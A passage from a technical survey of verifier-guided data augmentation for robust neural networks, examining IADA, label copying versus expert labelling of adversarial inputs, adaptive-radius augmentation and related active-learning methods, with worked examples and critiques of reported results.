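| One radius, MIPVerify | MNIST, 4,804 ReLUs, trained on inputs from PGD | 135.74 s | 79 days |
| One radius, α,β-CROWN | CIFAR-10 at 2/255, certified training | at least 65.8 s | at least 38 days |
| Nearest input, binary search | small MNIST networks | 9,781 s | 15.5 years |
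| PGD, one radius | CIFAR-10 | 0.002 s | under 2 minutes |

The first two rows use averages from Tjeng and colleagues, the fourth uses an average from Bosman and colleagues, and the fifth comes from the *E-Globe* comparison. The third row includes only the timeouts in Kaulen's run, which are 6.58% of the images at 1,000 seconds each, so the true time is higher. Searches around different roots are independent, so 100 machines would cut each time by a factor of 100, but the search for nearest inputs would still take about eight weeks.

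Kaulen's run also gives an estimate of how many new inputs such a search would find. The CIFAR-10 network in the third row classified 83.54% of the test images correctly. α,β-CROWN proved 66.04% of all images safe at 2/255 and timed out on 6.58%. If all the timeouts were on correctly classified images, about 10.9% of the images were classified correctly but had a label-changing input in the ball. At that rate, a training set of 50,000 would give about 5,500 new inputs. The 38 days spent on timeouts would produce none of them, and an attack would probably find nearly all of them within minutes.

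These figures are for a single version of each network's weights. With 100 examples per weight update, one pass through 50,000 examples contains 500 updates, so most proofs would be out of date before the pass ended. Repeating the search once per pass for 100 passes would take about 200 days on one machine for the first network in the table, more than 21 years for the second and more than 10 years for the third. A training method that uses a verifier therefore has to search around far fewer roots, or search far less often.

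## Which label the found input should carry

Every input a search returns needs a label before it can join the training set, and the verifier can't supply one. It works only with the network's weights, so it shows that the network predicts a class other than the root's, but not what the input really is. If a search alters a handwritten 4 until the network predicts 9, the image may still be a 4 to any reader or may have become a 9, and both cases satisfy the same constraints.

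### True and false adversaries

The found input should carry the root's label if it is a true adversary, meaning that its real class is the same as the root's and the network misclassifies it. A false adversary belongs to a different class and should carry the label of that class, which the network may already predict.

Liu and Liu's robot task produces both kinds. Each input lists ten positions of a person's two wrists, recorded over about 0.3 seconds while the person builds with LEGO pieces. The classes include assembling (joining two pieces in place), reaching (moving a wrist towards a piece) and retrieving (bringing the piece back). *Data-Efficient Behavior Prediction for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ruixuan Liu, 2021), a thesis that describes IADA at greater length, shows an assembling trajectory that the search altered so that the left wrist moved much further vertically. The expert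 labelled the result as reaching.

Small changes can have this effect because the classes differ in how far the wrist travels. Suppose the search shifts the first position by 0.05 in one direction and the last by 0.05 in the other, with the positions in between shifted proportionally. A recording of a wrist at rest then shows a drift of 0.1, although no coordinate has changed by more than 0.05, the search radius Liu and Liu used for this task.

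False adversaries are rare near handwritten digits. Liu and Liu found a much larger share of true adversaries on MNIST than on the trajectories or on an artificial task with two coordinates. *Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Control Systems* (Changliu Liu, 2023) reproduces a page from an earlier draft of the IADA paper with the explanation that altering one or a few pixels does not change the digit, whereas altering one coordinate of a trajectory can change the movement. This can't be the whole explanation, because the nearest input under the L-infinity distance usually changes nearly every pixel. The small size of the changes probably matters more. The minimum distortion on Liu and Liu's MNIST networks averaged between 0.007 and 0.016, or about two to four of the 256 brightness levels per pixel, which a person would hardly notice.

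### What a wrong label does to the decision boundary

A one-dimensional example shows the effect of a wrong label. Suppose the true class is A for inputs below 0.5 and B for the rest. The training set has an A example at 0.36 and a B example at 0.56. Training always puts the network's boundary halfway between the highest A example and the lowest B example, so the boundary starts at 0.46. In each round, a search around the A example returns the nearest label-changing input, which lies on the boundary. The table compares giving this input the root's label, A, with asking an expert who knows its true class.

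| Round | Found input (copying) | Copied label | New boundary | Found input (expert) | Expert label | New boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | A | 0.51 | 0.46 | A | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.51 | A (wrong) | 0.535 | 0.51 | B | 0.485 |
| 3 | 0.535 | A (wrong) | 0.5475 | 0.485 | A | 0.4975 |
| 4 | 0.5475 | A (wrong) | 0.55375 | 0.4975 | A | 0.50375 |

The input found in round 1 is a true adversary, so copying the training example's label moves the boundary closer to the real one. From round 2 on, copying pushes the boundary further past 0.5, and only the B example at 0.56 stops it. The expert's labels amount to a binary search for the real boundary, because each label halves the interval that contains it. The false adversary in round 2 is as useful to this search as the true ones, if it is labeled correctly.

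Searches around the B example return the same inputs as searches around the A example, because both end at the same boundary. Copying the label of the starting example then adds each input twice, once as A and once as B, and the two labels cancel out. The boundary stays at 0.46, even though moving it would have helped. In a real training set the two sides rarely balance, and the boundary tends to move away from the class with more roots near it and into the other class.

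### Copying every label

Copying the root's label takes no human effort. Ordinary adversarial training does it, and so do Spiegelman and colleagues in active learning. The draft on Changliu Liu's slides compares IADA with a label-copying method on the wrist trajectories. With copied labels, accuracy fell from 82.53% after 500 epochs to 58.52% after 5,000. Ordinary training reached 81.55% after 5,000 epochs, and IADA 92.03%. On MNIST, copying labels worked better than ordinary training. The draft attributes the failure of copying on the other tasks mainly to wrong labels.

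IADA also searches around the inputs that the expert has labelled, so the gap between it and the copying method does not measure the value of correct labels alone. That extra search can't explain why copying did 23 percentage points worse than adding no inputs at all, so wrong labels are the most likely cause. The evidence is narrow because the training data came from two recordings of one person doing one task, and the test data from a third.

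The published version also compares IADA with COAP on the artificial task. COAP optimises a provable bound on the loss over the whole ball, so it effectively gives every point in the ball the root's label. It failed at a radius of 0.1 but worked at 0.01. Liu and Liu explain that the larger ball contains too many false adversaries, and that COAP's loose bounds make this worse.

### Asking an expert every time

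An expert can label both kinds of adversary correctly, but the number of questions grows with the number of searches. On some tasks, IADA searches the neighborhoods of up to 5,000 roots per round. If every search found an input and each answer took five seconds, the expert would need about seven hours per round. Liu and Liu report that human checking took the largest share of training time on the artificial task, but a program assigned those labels from the known answer, so the result gives little indication of how long a person would need.

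The expert's labels are also uncertain. Ruixuan Liu calls the labelling subjective and shows three altered trajectories that the expert could not label. The expert saw each trajectory drawn over the camera image, which hides movement towards or away from the camera. The thesis gives two different expert labels for one false adversary, "reaching" in the text and "retrieving" in the caption.

This difficulty is likely to grow as training succeeds, because the found inputs lie on the network's decision boundary, and an accurate network's boundary is close to the real one, where people disagree most. When the expert can't label an input, IADA gives it the root's label anyway, but puts it in a temporary set that it empties before the next round of searches. A trajectory that made no sense to a person can still influence the weights for a while, so leaving it out would be safer.

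### Asking only beyond a distance d

In its simplest form, IADA consults the expert only when the found input is further from the root than a threshold d, which the user sets to suit the application. Otherwise it copies the root's label, assuming that an input so close to the root probably belongs to the same class. Only inputs with expert labels become permanent training examples and new roots, so a wrongly copied label cannot spread to further inputs, although it still affects the weights.

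The assumption holds when d is smaller than the distance from the root to the nearest input of another real class. In the one-coordinate example, the A example at 0.36 is 0.14 from the real boundary, so d = 0.12 is safe for it. The B example at 0.56 is only 0.06 from the real boundary. The first search around it returns 0.46, which is 0.1 away. With d = 0.12, IADA would label this input B, although it is really A. A single threshold has to be small enough for the root closest to the real boundary, which leads to unnecessary questions about all the others.

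Emptying the temporary set doesn't correct the copied labels in this example. Each new search uses a network already trained on the last copied label, so the boundary has moved and the next found input is further out. The drift stops only when the found input lies further than d from the root and the expert has to label it, or when the ball contains no label-changing input and the search returns nothing.

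The meaning of a small ε* also changes during training. Early on, many roots have a small ε* because the network is inaccurate, and most of the found inputs do belong to the root's class. Once the network is accurate, a root with a small ε* probably lies close to another class, and the found input may lie on either side of the real boundary. IADA gives priority to the roots with the smallest ε*, so late in training it copies labels without a check where they are most likely to be wrong. Lowering d as training goes on would reduce this risk but require more questions.

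IADA's full rule adds a filter against meaningless inputs, such as an image that shows two digits at once or a movement that no arm could make. An ensemble, a model that combines several networks, judges whether a person could interpret the input. Liu and Liu state that the expert has to check an input if its distance exceeds d or if the ensemble judges it meaningful. Read literally, this rule can only add to the inputs that the distance test already sends to the expert. The expert still has to check distant, meaningless inputs, and now also close, meaningful ones, which probably make up most of the close inputs. Replacing "or" with "and" would save the expert's time. Ruixuan Liu concedes that an ensemble accurate enough to remove every meaningless input is hard to build, which leaves the expert with extra work. For MNIST and the artificial task, Liu and Liu used only the distance.

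### Half the distance to the nearest other class

The training set itself can suggest a separate threshold for each root. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, write ρ(x) for the distance from an example x to the nearest example with a different label. They surround each example with a ball of radius c · ρ(x) and give every point in the ball the label of x. If c is at most 1/2, balls with different labels cannot overlap. Suppose that some point z lay inside the balls around both x and x′, which have different labels. Each ball excludes its surface, so

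‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖x − z‖ + ‖z − x′‖ < ρ(x)/2 + ρ(x′)/2 ≤ ‖x − x′‖.

The last step holds because x and x′ are examples with different labels, so ρ(x) and ρ(x′) are each at most the distance between them. A number can't be smaller than itself, so no such z exists. The argument uses only the triangle inequality, so it also works for the L-infinity distance.

Copied labels within these balls can still be wrong, even though they can't contradict each other. In the one-coordinate example, ρ is 0.2 for both examples, so each ball has a radius of 0.1. The ball around the B example runs from 0.46 to 0.66, but inputs between 0.46 and 0.5 belong to A. The rule would be right only if the real boundary lay halfway between the two examples. With c = 1/4, the A ball ends at 0.41 and the B ball starts at 0.51, so every copied label is correct.

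The gap between a consistent label and a correct one is bigger for images. Images of two different digits usually differ at some pixel by almost the full range from black to white, so half of ρ is close to 0.5. A change of 0.45 per pixel can turn a black background into 0.45 and a white stroke into 0.55, which almost erases the digit and leaves room to draw a faint one of another class. Half of ρ is therefore an upper limit on the copying distance, but much too large to use as the threshold. A mislabelled example has the opposite effect. It makes ρ very small for its neighbours, so more of their found inputs go to the expert.

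Chowdhury and Urner also explain why copying a label to every input within a fixed radius can fail badly. In one of their examples, all inputs lie at two points that have different labels and are closer together than the radius. A classifier that is constant within that radius of each point must give both points the same label, so it is wrong for half of the inputs.

### What the adaptive rule provably preserves

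Chowdhury and Urner's theorem concerns the 1-nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new input the label of the closest training example. They replace each example with one or more random points from its ball, using c = 1/2. If there are two classes and labels are deterministic, meaning that each input has exactly one correct class, the classifier's error on new inputs still approaches zero as the training set grows. The theorem does not show that the random points help.

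The proof divides the input space into cells of diameter r/3. With enough examples, few new inputs fall into an empty cell. Suppose a new input shares its cell only with examples of its own class, but the nearest added point comes from an example of the other class. Because c is 1/2, that example must lie within r of the new input, so the new input is within r of the real boundary. For a small enough r, few inputs are that close.

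The number of examples that the theorem requires, for inputs with k coordinates, is

n ≥ (3√k / r)ᵏ / (e · τ · δ),

where τ is the permitted error rate, δ is the probability that the guarantee fails, e is about 2.718, and r is the largest distance within which at most a share τ of inputs lie near the real boundary. (The proof bounds two sources of error by τ each, so strictly it supports a total of 2τ.) With two coordinates, r = 0.1 and τ = δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 265,000 examples. For MNIST's 784 coordinates it requires more than 10³⁷⁴, so the theorem offers no practical guarantee for images.

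For other learners that approach the best possible error as data grows, Chowdhury and Urner only conjecture that the same holds. They tested neural networks in small experiments, with two hidden layers of ten units and c = 2/3, which allows balls with different labels to overlap. On one artificial dataset, the error was 21% without added points, 37% with a fixed radius of 2 and 4% with the adaptive radius. On six small real datasets, the adaptive radius gave the lowest error or tied for it, but the differences may amount to only a few cases. On the immunotherapy data, for instance, the error fell from 18.5% to 7.4%, and all the reported rates are multiples of 1/27, so the improvement is probably three patients. The added points were also random, which makes them easier to label than inputs that a search has placed on the decision boundary.

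### When the real class changes and the prediction does not

A verifier searches only for changed predictions, so it never returns an input whose real class has changed while the prediction has stayed the same. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) calls such inputs invariance-based adversarial examples. The researchers constructed small perturbations that changed the class according to human labellers, although the networks were provably robust to perturbations of that size. They also found that defences against inputs that change the prediction reduce a network's accuracy on invariance-based examples.

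Copied labels produce this failure in the one-coordinate example. After four rounds of copying, the boundary is at 0.55375, so a verifier can correctly prove that the network's prediction does not change within the ball of radius 0.19 around 0.36. But every input in that ball above 0.5 belongs to B, and the network predicts A for all of them.

Expert labels help only if the search finds an input to label. When the model's boundary has passed the true one but still lies in the ball, the search returns a false adversary, and the expert's label moves the model's boundary back. If the model's boundary has moved out of the ball, the search returns nothing. With a radius of 0.1, this happens after round 1, when the model's boundary is at 0.51, which is 0.15 from the root.

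### Label errors in adversarial training

A copied label can be misleading even when the most likely class has not changed. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) treats the real label as a probability for each class. A perturbation can shift these probabilities while the training set keeps the original label. This mismatch puts a lower limit on the label noise. If people would call the root a 4 in 99% of cases and the found input a 4 in 60%, a copied label of 4 is right more often than not but far too confident. Soft labels, which record the probability of each class, would fit such inputs better.

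*Understanding Data Augmentation under Label Noise* (2026) separates two sources of error, the share of examples whose labels were wrong from the start and the share of correctly labelled examples that augmentation moves by at least r(x), the distance from x to the boundary of a classifier trained on cleaned data. If 2% of labels are wrong and augmentation moves 10% of the remaining examples that far, the total is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 11.8%. The chance of moving that far is at most the expected size of the change divided by r(x), so an average change of 0.01 with a margin r(x) of 0.05 gives at most 20%. This fits IADA's assumption that smaller changes are safer, but safety also depends on the margin, which a fixed d ignores.

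Copying also passes on any mistake in the root's label. *FrameShield* (2025), a paper on detecting anomalies in video, argues that adversarial training amplifies such mistakes. If a normal clip is mislabeled "anomaly", the perturbation makes it look even more normal, and training then forces the network to classify it as an anomaly. The network has to learn an unstable boundary to fit these examples, and training may not converge. An expert who labels the found input directly would catch the mistake.

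*Robust Alignment* (2026) reduces the perturbation instead of changing the label. It finds that, for correctly classified training examples near the decision boundary, the perturbation size hardly affects the network's final robustness, while moderate perturbations improve its accuracy on unaltered inputs. Its method therefore perturbs these examples less and those further from the boundary fully. For the policies above, this suggests that dropping a found input near another class loses little when no expert is available to label it.

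## Adding nearest inputs to the training set with expert labels

IADA periodically pauses training, searches for the nearest inputs around some of the training examples, has an expert label them, adds them to the training set and resumes. Ruixuan Liu tested it on an artificial task with two coordinates, on MNIST, and on the wrist movements of a person building with LEGO pieces. A later paper by Liu and Liu added camera images of a person who may want a robot to hand over a tool.

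### The two-level objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimise the average loss L over the original dataset D₀. Liu adds a second dataset, D_adv, whose contents depend on the weights:

choose θ to minimise the average of L(θ; x, y) over all (x, y) in D₀ ∪ D_adv,

where D_adv contains one pair (x′, label(x′)) for each root in D₀ whose ball contains a label change, and x′ is the label-changing input nearest to that root.

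Every x′ lies on the decision boundary of the current network, so x′ is out of date once training on it moves the boundary. An exact solution would require a new search around every root after every weight update. IADA approximates this by searching with fixed weights and then training for hundreds of epochs on fixed data, so it mostly trains on nearest inputs found for an older version of the network. Liu gives no bound on how far the result may be from a solution of the original problem.

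### One round

Inputs with expert labels become permanent examples and new roots, while inputs with copied labels go into a temporary set.

A priority queue determines the order of the searches. It ranks roots by their level and, within a level, by their distortion, with the smallest first. The original examples have level 0, an input found from one of them has level 1, an input found from that one has level 2, and so on. Ranking by level first keeps the search close to real data for as long as possible. One round goes like this:

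1. Empty the temporary set.
2. Take the first root from the queue and search its ball.
3. If the search finds nothing, go on to the next root.
4. If it finds an input and the expert labels it, store the input permanently and put both the input and its root in the queue.
5. If it finds an input that the expert does not label, copy the root's label and put the input in the temporary set.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the queue is empty or the number of searches reaches a limit, C. Then train on all the data until the next round.

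A second setting, r, determines how often a round takes place. Liu used r = 500 on all three tasks, with C = 5,000 on the artificial and wrist-movement tasks and C = 2,000 on MNIST. He gives no unit for r, but epochs fit the results best. If r is in epochs, a run of 5,000 epochs contains about ten rounds and a run of 1,000 epochs about two.

IADA asks the expert about inputs farther than a threshold d from the training example, and the extreme values of d give two familiar methods. If d is as large as ε, no input goes to the expert because of its distance, and IADA becomes adversarial training on nearest inputs. If d is 0, IADA asks the expert about every input.

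### Two rounds on one example

Suppose the earlier one-coordinate task has its real boundary at 0.5, an A example at 0.36 and a B example at 0.56, and the network's boundary is halfway between the highest A and the lowest B. Let ε = 0.12 and d = 0.04, and suppose that IADA searches around each root once per round. The table tracks the A example.

| Round | Boundary | Root | Found input | Label | Result |
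|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.36, level 0 | 0.46, at distance 0.10 | A, from the expert | 0.46 becomes a root at level 1 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.36, level 0 | none within 0.12 | | 0.36 leaves the queue |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.46, level 1 | 0.51, at distance 0.05 | B, from the expert | 0.51 becomes a root at level 2 |

In round 2 the boundary has moved to more than ε from the original example, but it is within ε of the input found in round 1, so the search can continue from there. By searching around inputs found in earlier rounds, IADA can move further than ε from the original data. The searches around the B example also return 0.46 and 0.51, so they add only repeats.

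After round 2 the boundary is at 0.485. The roots at 0.46 and 0.51 are both 0.025 from it, which is less than d, so in round 3 IADA copies both of their labels, A and B, to the same input. The original B example is 0.075 from the boundary, so IADA still asks the expert about the input its search finds, and the expert's answer, A, resolves the conflict. IADA asks only because an original example happens to lie between d and ε from the boundary.

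The trace also shows two gaps in the pseudocode. A root goes back into the queue only if the expert has labelled the input found from it. If we follow the pseudocode literally, we never search from the example at 0.36 again, even if later training moves the boundary back towards it. The roots at 0.46 and 0.51 leave the queue permanently in round 3.

The other gap concerns inputs that enter the queue in the middle of a round. A new input lies on the boundary, so a search around it before the weights change returns a near-copy, at a distance of almost 0. On the artificial task, Liu allowed 5,000 searches per round but started with 500 or 1,000 examples, so the searches could easily reach such inputs. Liu's program may handle both cases differently, but anyone who implements IADA from the pseudocode has to decide how to handle them.

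### The headline gains

In the abstract of the workshop paper on IADA, Liu and Liu report accuracy gains over ordinary training of 1.77% on the artificial task, 3.76% on MNIST and 10.85% on the motion data, and a 107.4% increase in the average perturbation bound on MNIST. This bound is the mean minimum distortion over the test images, counting misclassified images as 0.

The tables in Liu's thesis show that most of these figures are relative gains, which are slightly larger than the differences in percentage points. On the artificial task, accuracy rose from 97.78% to 99.51%, a gain of 1.73 points, or 1.77% in relative terms. On the motion data, accuracy rose from 81.55% to 92.03%, a gain of 10.48 points, or 12.85% in relative terms. The published figure of 10.85% matches neither, so it may be a misprint or come from an earlier run.

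### MNIST

Liu compared IADA with ordinary training and with COAP (convex outer adversarial polytope), the form of certified training that optimises a provable bound on the loss over the ball. In the two-input network of the earlier sections with ε = 0.12, the margin is 0.3 at the root and at least 0.06 throughout the ball, but the triangle relaxation proves only a lower bound of −0.06. With two classes, the usual loss is ln(1 + e^(−margin)), so the loss at this root would be 0.55 in ordinary training and 0.72 in COAP.

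The next table gives the accuracy of each MNIST network, with its average perturbation bound in brackets.

| Training images | Epochs | Ordinary | COAP | IADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 87.60% (0.00719) | 88.30% (0.01393) | 89.60% (0.01491) |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 84.85% (0.00689) | 85.30% (0.01346) | 87.05% (0.01309) |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 82.45% (0.00821) | 83.95% (0.01495) | 85.55% (0.01361) |
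| 500 | 1,000 | 80.80% (0.00975) | 80.90% (0.01599) | 82.55% (0.01301) |
| 500 | 2,000 | 80.80% (0.01006) | 80.75% (0.01521) | 82.85% (0.01094) |
| 500 | 3,000 | 80.70% (0.00972) | 80.65% (0.01492) | 83.10% (0.01641) |

IADA was the most accurate in every row, beating ordinary training by 1.75 to 3.10 points. The two headline figures are the most favourable results from different rows. The 3.76% accuracy gain comes from the networks trained on 1,000 images, and the 107.4% gain in the bound comes from those trained on 3,000. In the other rows, the bound rose by 9% to 90%. COAP had a larger bound than IADA in four of the six rows, as expected, since it optimises such a bound directly.

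Every accuracy in the table is a multiple of 0.05%, which suggests that Liu tested on 2,000 images rather than all 10,000 in the MNIST test set. If so, the gains over ordinary training amount to 35 to 62 more images classified correctly. Liu reports no repeated runs, so it is unclear how much of the gain would remain with a different random start, although accuracy improved in all six rows.

IADA with 500 images reached 82.55%, about the same as ordinary training with 1,000 (82.45%). IADA with 1,000 images reached 85.55%, slightly more than ordinary training with 2,000 (84.85%). In these results, IADA helped about as much as doubling a small dataset. But labelling 500 more ordinary digits would have helped the smallest set as much as IADA did, so whether IADA saves labelling effort depends on how many added inputs the expert had to label, which Liu does not report.

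The expert may have labeled few inputs on MNIST. Liu does not state d for this task, but Liu and Liu used 0.01 on both tasks in their later paper. If he used the same value here, many of the found inputs fell within the threshold and received copied labels, since the average distortion for the ordinary networks was between 0.007 and 0.010. Much of the gain on MNIST could then come from these copied labels, which are mostly correct near handwritten digits.

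### The artificial task and its random-point control

In the artificial task, one class fills a rectangle and two circles and the other fills the rest of the plane. This is the only task on which Liu tested whether the verifier's choice of inputs matters. He gave ordinary training and COAP as many extra points as IADA had added, but drew them at random from the whole input space. Their labels presumably came from the known class regions, as IADA's did.

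| Examples | Epochs | Ordinary | Ordinary + random | COAP | COAP + random | IADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 97.16% | 95.62% | 97.22% | 98.01% | 97.62% |
| 500 | 1,000 | 94.97% | 94.97% | 95.89% | 95.69% | 95.53% |
| 500 | 10,000 | 97.93% | 98.46% | 97.61% | 98.55% | 99.01% |
| 500 | 50,000 | 97.78% | 98.99% | 97.31% | 99.39% | 99.51% |

After 50,000 epochs, IADA was 1.73 percentage points more accurate than ordinary training. Adding random points to ordinary training gave a gain of 1.21 percentage points, so about 70% of IADA's gain came from having more labelled data and about 30% from where the verifier placed it. COAP with random points came within 0.12 percentage points of IADA and was ahead in both short runs. But IADA beat ordinary training with random points in all four rows, and in the longest run it had about half as many errors, 0.49% against 1.01%.

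Liu concludes that IADA needs fewer additional points than random sampling, but the experiment did not test this because it gave every method the same number. It also used inputs with only two coordinates, the easiest case for random sampling, since a few hundred points cover a square quite densely. In 60 or 784 coordinates, the same number of points would cover almost none of the space, so the verifier's advantage could be larger. Nobody ran the random-sampling control on MNIST or the motion data.

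IADA's gain was largest when Liu made the training data unrepresentative. He still used 500 points, but 450 came from the surrounding class and 50 from the shapes, and those 50 lay in one half of each shape. He also removed all points of the surrounding class from the gap between the circles. Ordinary training reached at most 93.81% and COAP at most 93.48%. IADA reached 99.07% after 5,000 epochs and 99.54% at best, and plots of its predictions show that it filled in the missing halves. This is plausible because each labelled input moves the boundary a little further into the region without data. But randomly placed points with correct labels would also have landed in the missing halves, and Liu did not include the random-point control in this experiment, where it would have been most informative.

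### Wrist movements and handover images

The next table compares the best and the final accuracy of each method on the two robot tasks.

| Task | Method | Best accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly | Ordinary | 85.92% (1,000 epochs) | 81.55% (5,000 epochs) |
| Assembly | COAP | 83.95% (3,000 epochs) | 83.95% |
| Assembly | IADA | 92.03% (5,000 epochs) | 92.03% |
| Handover | Ordinary | 86.53% (500 epochs) | 86.53% (1,500 epochs) |
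| Handover | COAP | 87.73% (1,500 epochs) | 87.73% |
| Handover | IADA | 90.93% (1,500 epochs) | 90.93% |

In the assembly task, a network with one layer of 32 hidden units classifies the wrist movements. IADA searched with ε = 0.05, and the later paper gives d = 0.01. Ordinary training reached its best test accuracy after 1,000 epochs and then overfitted, so its accuracy on new data fell. In practice one would stop training near that peak, and measured against it, IADA's lead shrinks from 10.5 points to 6.1. Choosing the best epoch by test accuracy slightly overstates how well ordinary training does, because in practice one would choose it on separate data. After 1,000 epochs, IADA was slightly behind ordinary training, at 85.48%.

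The test set was also small. All the assembly accuracies are multiples of 1/916, to within rounding, which suggests 916 test inputs. That is about half a minute of movement at 30 frames per second, which fits the length of the shortest recordings. If there were 916 inputs, IADA classified 56 more of them correctly than ordinary training did at its peak, or less than two seconds of movement. Consecutive inputs share nine of their ten positions, so errors tend to come in runs, and a single misjudged movement could account for several percentage points. Liu had 45 recordings, of three people doing five tasks three times each, but used only three here. The expert could have labelled a few more real recordings instead, but Liu did not compare IADA with this obvious alternative.

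The handover task is harder for a verifier because the inputs are images and the network has convolution layers. Liu and Liu used α,β-CROWN for the searches, with ε = 0.1, d = 0.01, r = 100 and C = 300. They trained on 6.25% of the dataset, and only a tenth of the training images showed the person on the robot's left. The accuracies are all multiples of 1/750, which fits a dataset of 800 images with 50 for training and 750 for testing. If so, IADA classified 33 more images correctly than ordinary training and 24 more than COAP. It could also have run up to about 4,500 searches over 1,500 epochs. Most of these may have needed no expert, but the limits would allow several times as many questions to the expert as there are images in the dataset.

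COAP was a weak baseline on this task because it was almost the same as ordinary training. Liu and Liu set its radius to 10⁻⁶ because its accuracy deteriorated at larger radii. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that radius is about a four-thousandth of one brightness level. They attribute COAP's higher accuracy to a larger region of constant predictions around the training images, but a radius of 10⁻⁶ can hardly produce one. The small differences between COAP and ordinary training are more useful as an estimate of chance variation. COAP was 1.1 points behind after 500 epochs, 1.1 ahead after 1,000 and 1.2 ahead after 1,500. IADA's final lead over ordinary training was 4.4 points, more than three times as large as any of these differences, so chance probably does not explain all of it.

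Liu also used the minimum distortion after training to measure how far to trust each prediction on the assembly task. He modelled sensor noise as a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.0167 and took the probability that the noise stays below ε* as the network's confidence. An ε* of 0.0167 then gives a confidence of 68%, and an ε* of 0.05 gives 99.7%. In his plots, the IADA network's wrong predictions tend to have lower confidence than its correct ones, whereas the COAP network is confident in both. This fits the view that COAP pushes the boundary away from every example, including those that really lie near another class. The percentages mean little, because the formula treats the noise as one number, while each input has 60 coordinates.

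### Does the boundary converge to the real one?

Liu claims that, besides improving accuracy, the added data will converge to the real decision boundary and cover it completely in the limit, so that the network ends up with the correct boundary. He leaves the proof for future work.

The claim is too strong as stated. Suppose that in the one-coordinate example the inputs between 0.1 and 0.2 also belong to B, but the training set contains no example from that region. The network predicts A for everything below 0.46, so a search finds no label change near the region, and the expert never sees an input from it, no matter how many rounds follow. The unrepresentative artificial data did not have this problem because each of the three shapes contained some training points, so the network could form a boundary around each.

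Any proof would therefore have to assume that the training set has an example in or near every separate region of every class. It would also have to assume that the expert is always right, which is doubtful for movements the expert found ambiguous. The network's capacity also matters, because the boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces and can only approximate the two circles. The temporary set fills up again in each round, so the final weights reflect some copied labels unless one trains a little longer without them.

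### Run time and human effort

IADA took about 5 to 7 times as long as ordinary training on the artificial task, about 20 times as long on MNIST and about 100 times as long on the wrist movements. On the last two tasks, the searches and the human checks together took more than 85% of the time. Liu notes that the comparison is slightly unfair to IADA, because his program had to exchange data with a verifier written in another programming language. The ratio for the wrist movements is high partly because ordinary training of such a small network is very fast.

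Liu and Liu concede that IADA took significantly more training time and human effort than the other methods in their handover experiment. A fair comparison would give each method the same number of expert answers. For ordinary training, the expert could label new real examples or random points near the existing ones. For IADA, the expert would label the nearest inputs it finds. The difference in accuracy would then show how much the searches for nearest inputs help.

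### Searching an image generator instead

Some data can be labelled correctly without an expert. In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) trained a network to detect cars in pictures of roads, and generated all the pictures with a program. The program places one to three cars on a photograph of a road and sets the brightness, sharpness, contrast and colour. Fourteen numbers describe each picture. Because the program sets the position of each car, every picture comes with its correct label.

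Their method draws settings, renders the picture, runs the detector and keeps the picture if either precision (the share of reported cars that are real) or recall (the share of real cars that the detector reports) is below 0.75. After training on 1,500 pictures, the detector scored about 98% on both measures on 750 test pictures from the same program. Even so, they found 1,500 pictures on which it did much worse, added half of them to the training set and kept the other half for testing.

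Training on the larger set raised the detector's precision by 14.4 points and its recall by 14.6 on such difficult pictures when the settings were purely random. Standard augmentation, which crops, flips and blurs existing pictures, raised them by 4.9 and 4.5 points. These figures are averages over five experiments, so they are more reliable than IADA's single runs. Like IADA's experiments, however, these lacked a control for the effect of simply adding data. Dreossi and colleagues did not train a detector on 750 additional pictures drawn at random, without selecting those the detector got wrong, so the gain may come partly from new pictures of any kind.

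They also used the mistakes to guide later searches. A table of the settings behind each mistake showed, for example, that certain unusual cars and cluttered backgrounds were over-represented. Sampling from those settings produced 329 mistakes in 10,000 attempts, compared with 103 for random sampling. Training on 250 pictures found this way worked about as well as training on 750 found without it. Like IADA's priority queue, the table directs the search to where the network is weak, but it describes the weak spots in terms that a person can understand and act on.

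The generator can move a car across the road or change the scenery, which alters many pixels by much more than a ball of radius 0.1 allows while keeping the label correct. It can also produce scenes unlike anything in the training set, which IADA can reach only by small steps. But it can only produce scenes from its 35 backgrounds and 36 car models, and Dreossi and colleagues left real photographs for later work. For wrist movements or medical scans, a generator with reliable labels may not exist.

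Sampling also can't prove that a network makes no mistakes. Dreossi and colleagues repeated the loop and found that each round of mistakes took longer to collect, about 6 hours, then 14, then 26. They stopped the fourth round after more than 50 hours. They treat the increasing time as an informal measure of how far to trust the network. A verifier that finishes gives a definite answer, but only about one small ball, while their measure covers a much larger set of scenes.

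## Adding several found inputs for each labelled example

In IADA, an expert labels the inputs that the search finds. Spiegelman and colleagues instead have the expert label real examples, then run a verifier around each one to get as many as ten more training inputs without asking the expert again. Each added input gets the example's label, which yields more training data per answer but risks wrong labels.

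### Choosing which examples to label

Labelling inputs often costs much more than collecting them. A hospital may store thousands of scans but need a radiologist for every diagnosis. Active learning reduces this cost by labelling only selected examples. It usually starts with a large pool of unlabelled inputs and a small random set that a person has labelled. In each round, a program trains the network on the labelled examples, scores the rest of the pool, sends the highest-scoring batch to a person for labelling, and adds the newly labelled examples to the training set. This repeats until the labelling budget runs out.

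Some scores measure uncertainty, for example how little probability the network gives to its own prediction. Choosing inputs by uncertainty alone can waste labels, because if the pool contains fifty near-copies of one ambiguous image, all fifty score highly. Other methods choose a batch that covers the variety of the pool, and BADGE combines the two aims. It calculates how strongly, and in which direction, each input would change the output layer's weights, then picks a batch of inputs whose changes are large and point in different directions.

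Distance to the decision boundary is another measure of uncertainty. DFAL, a method from 2018, estimates this distance with a gradient attack called DeepFool and asks a person to label the inputs that need the smallest change to cross the boundary. For each one, it also adds the changed input that DeepFool found to the training set, with the same label the person gave the original. DFAL therefore got a second training example from each label before verifiers were used to do so.

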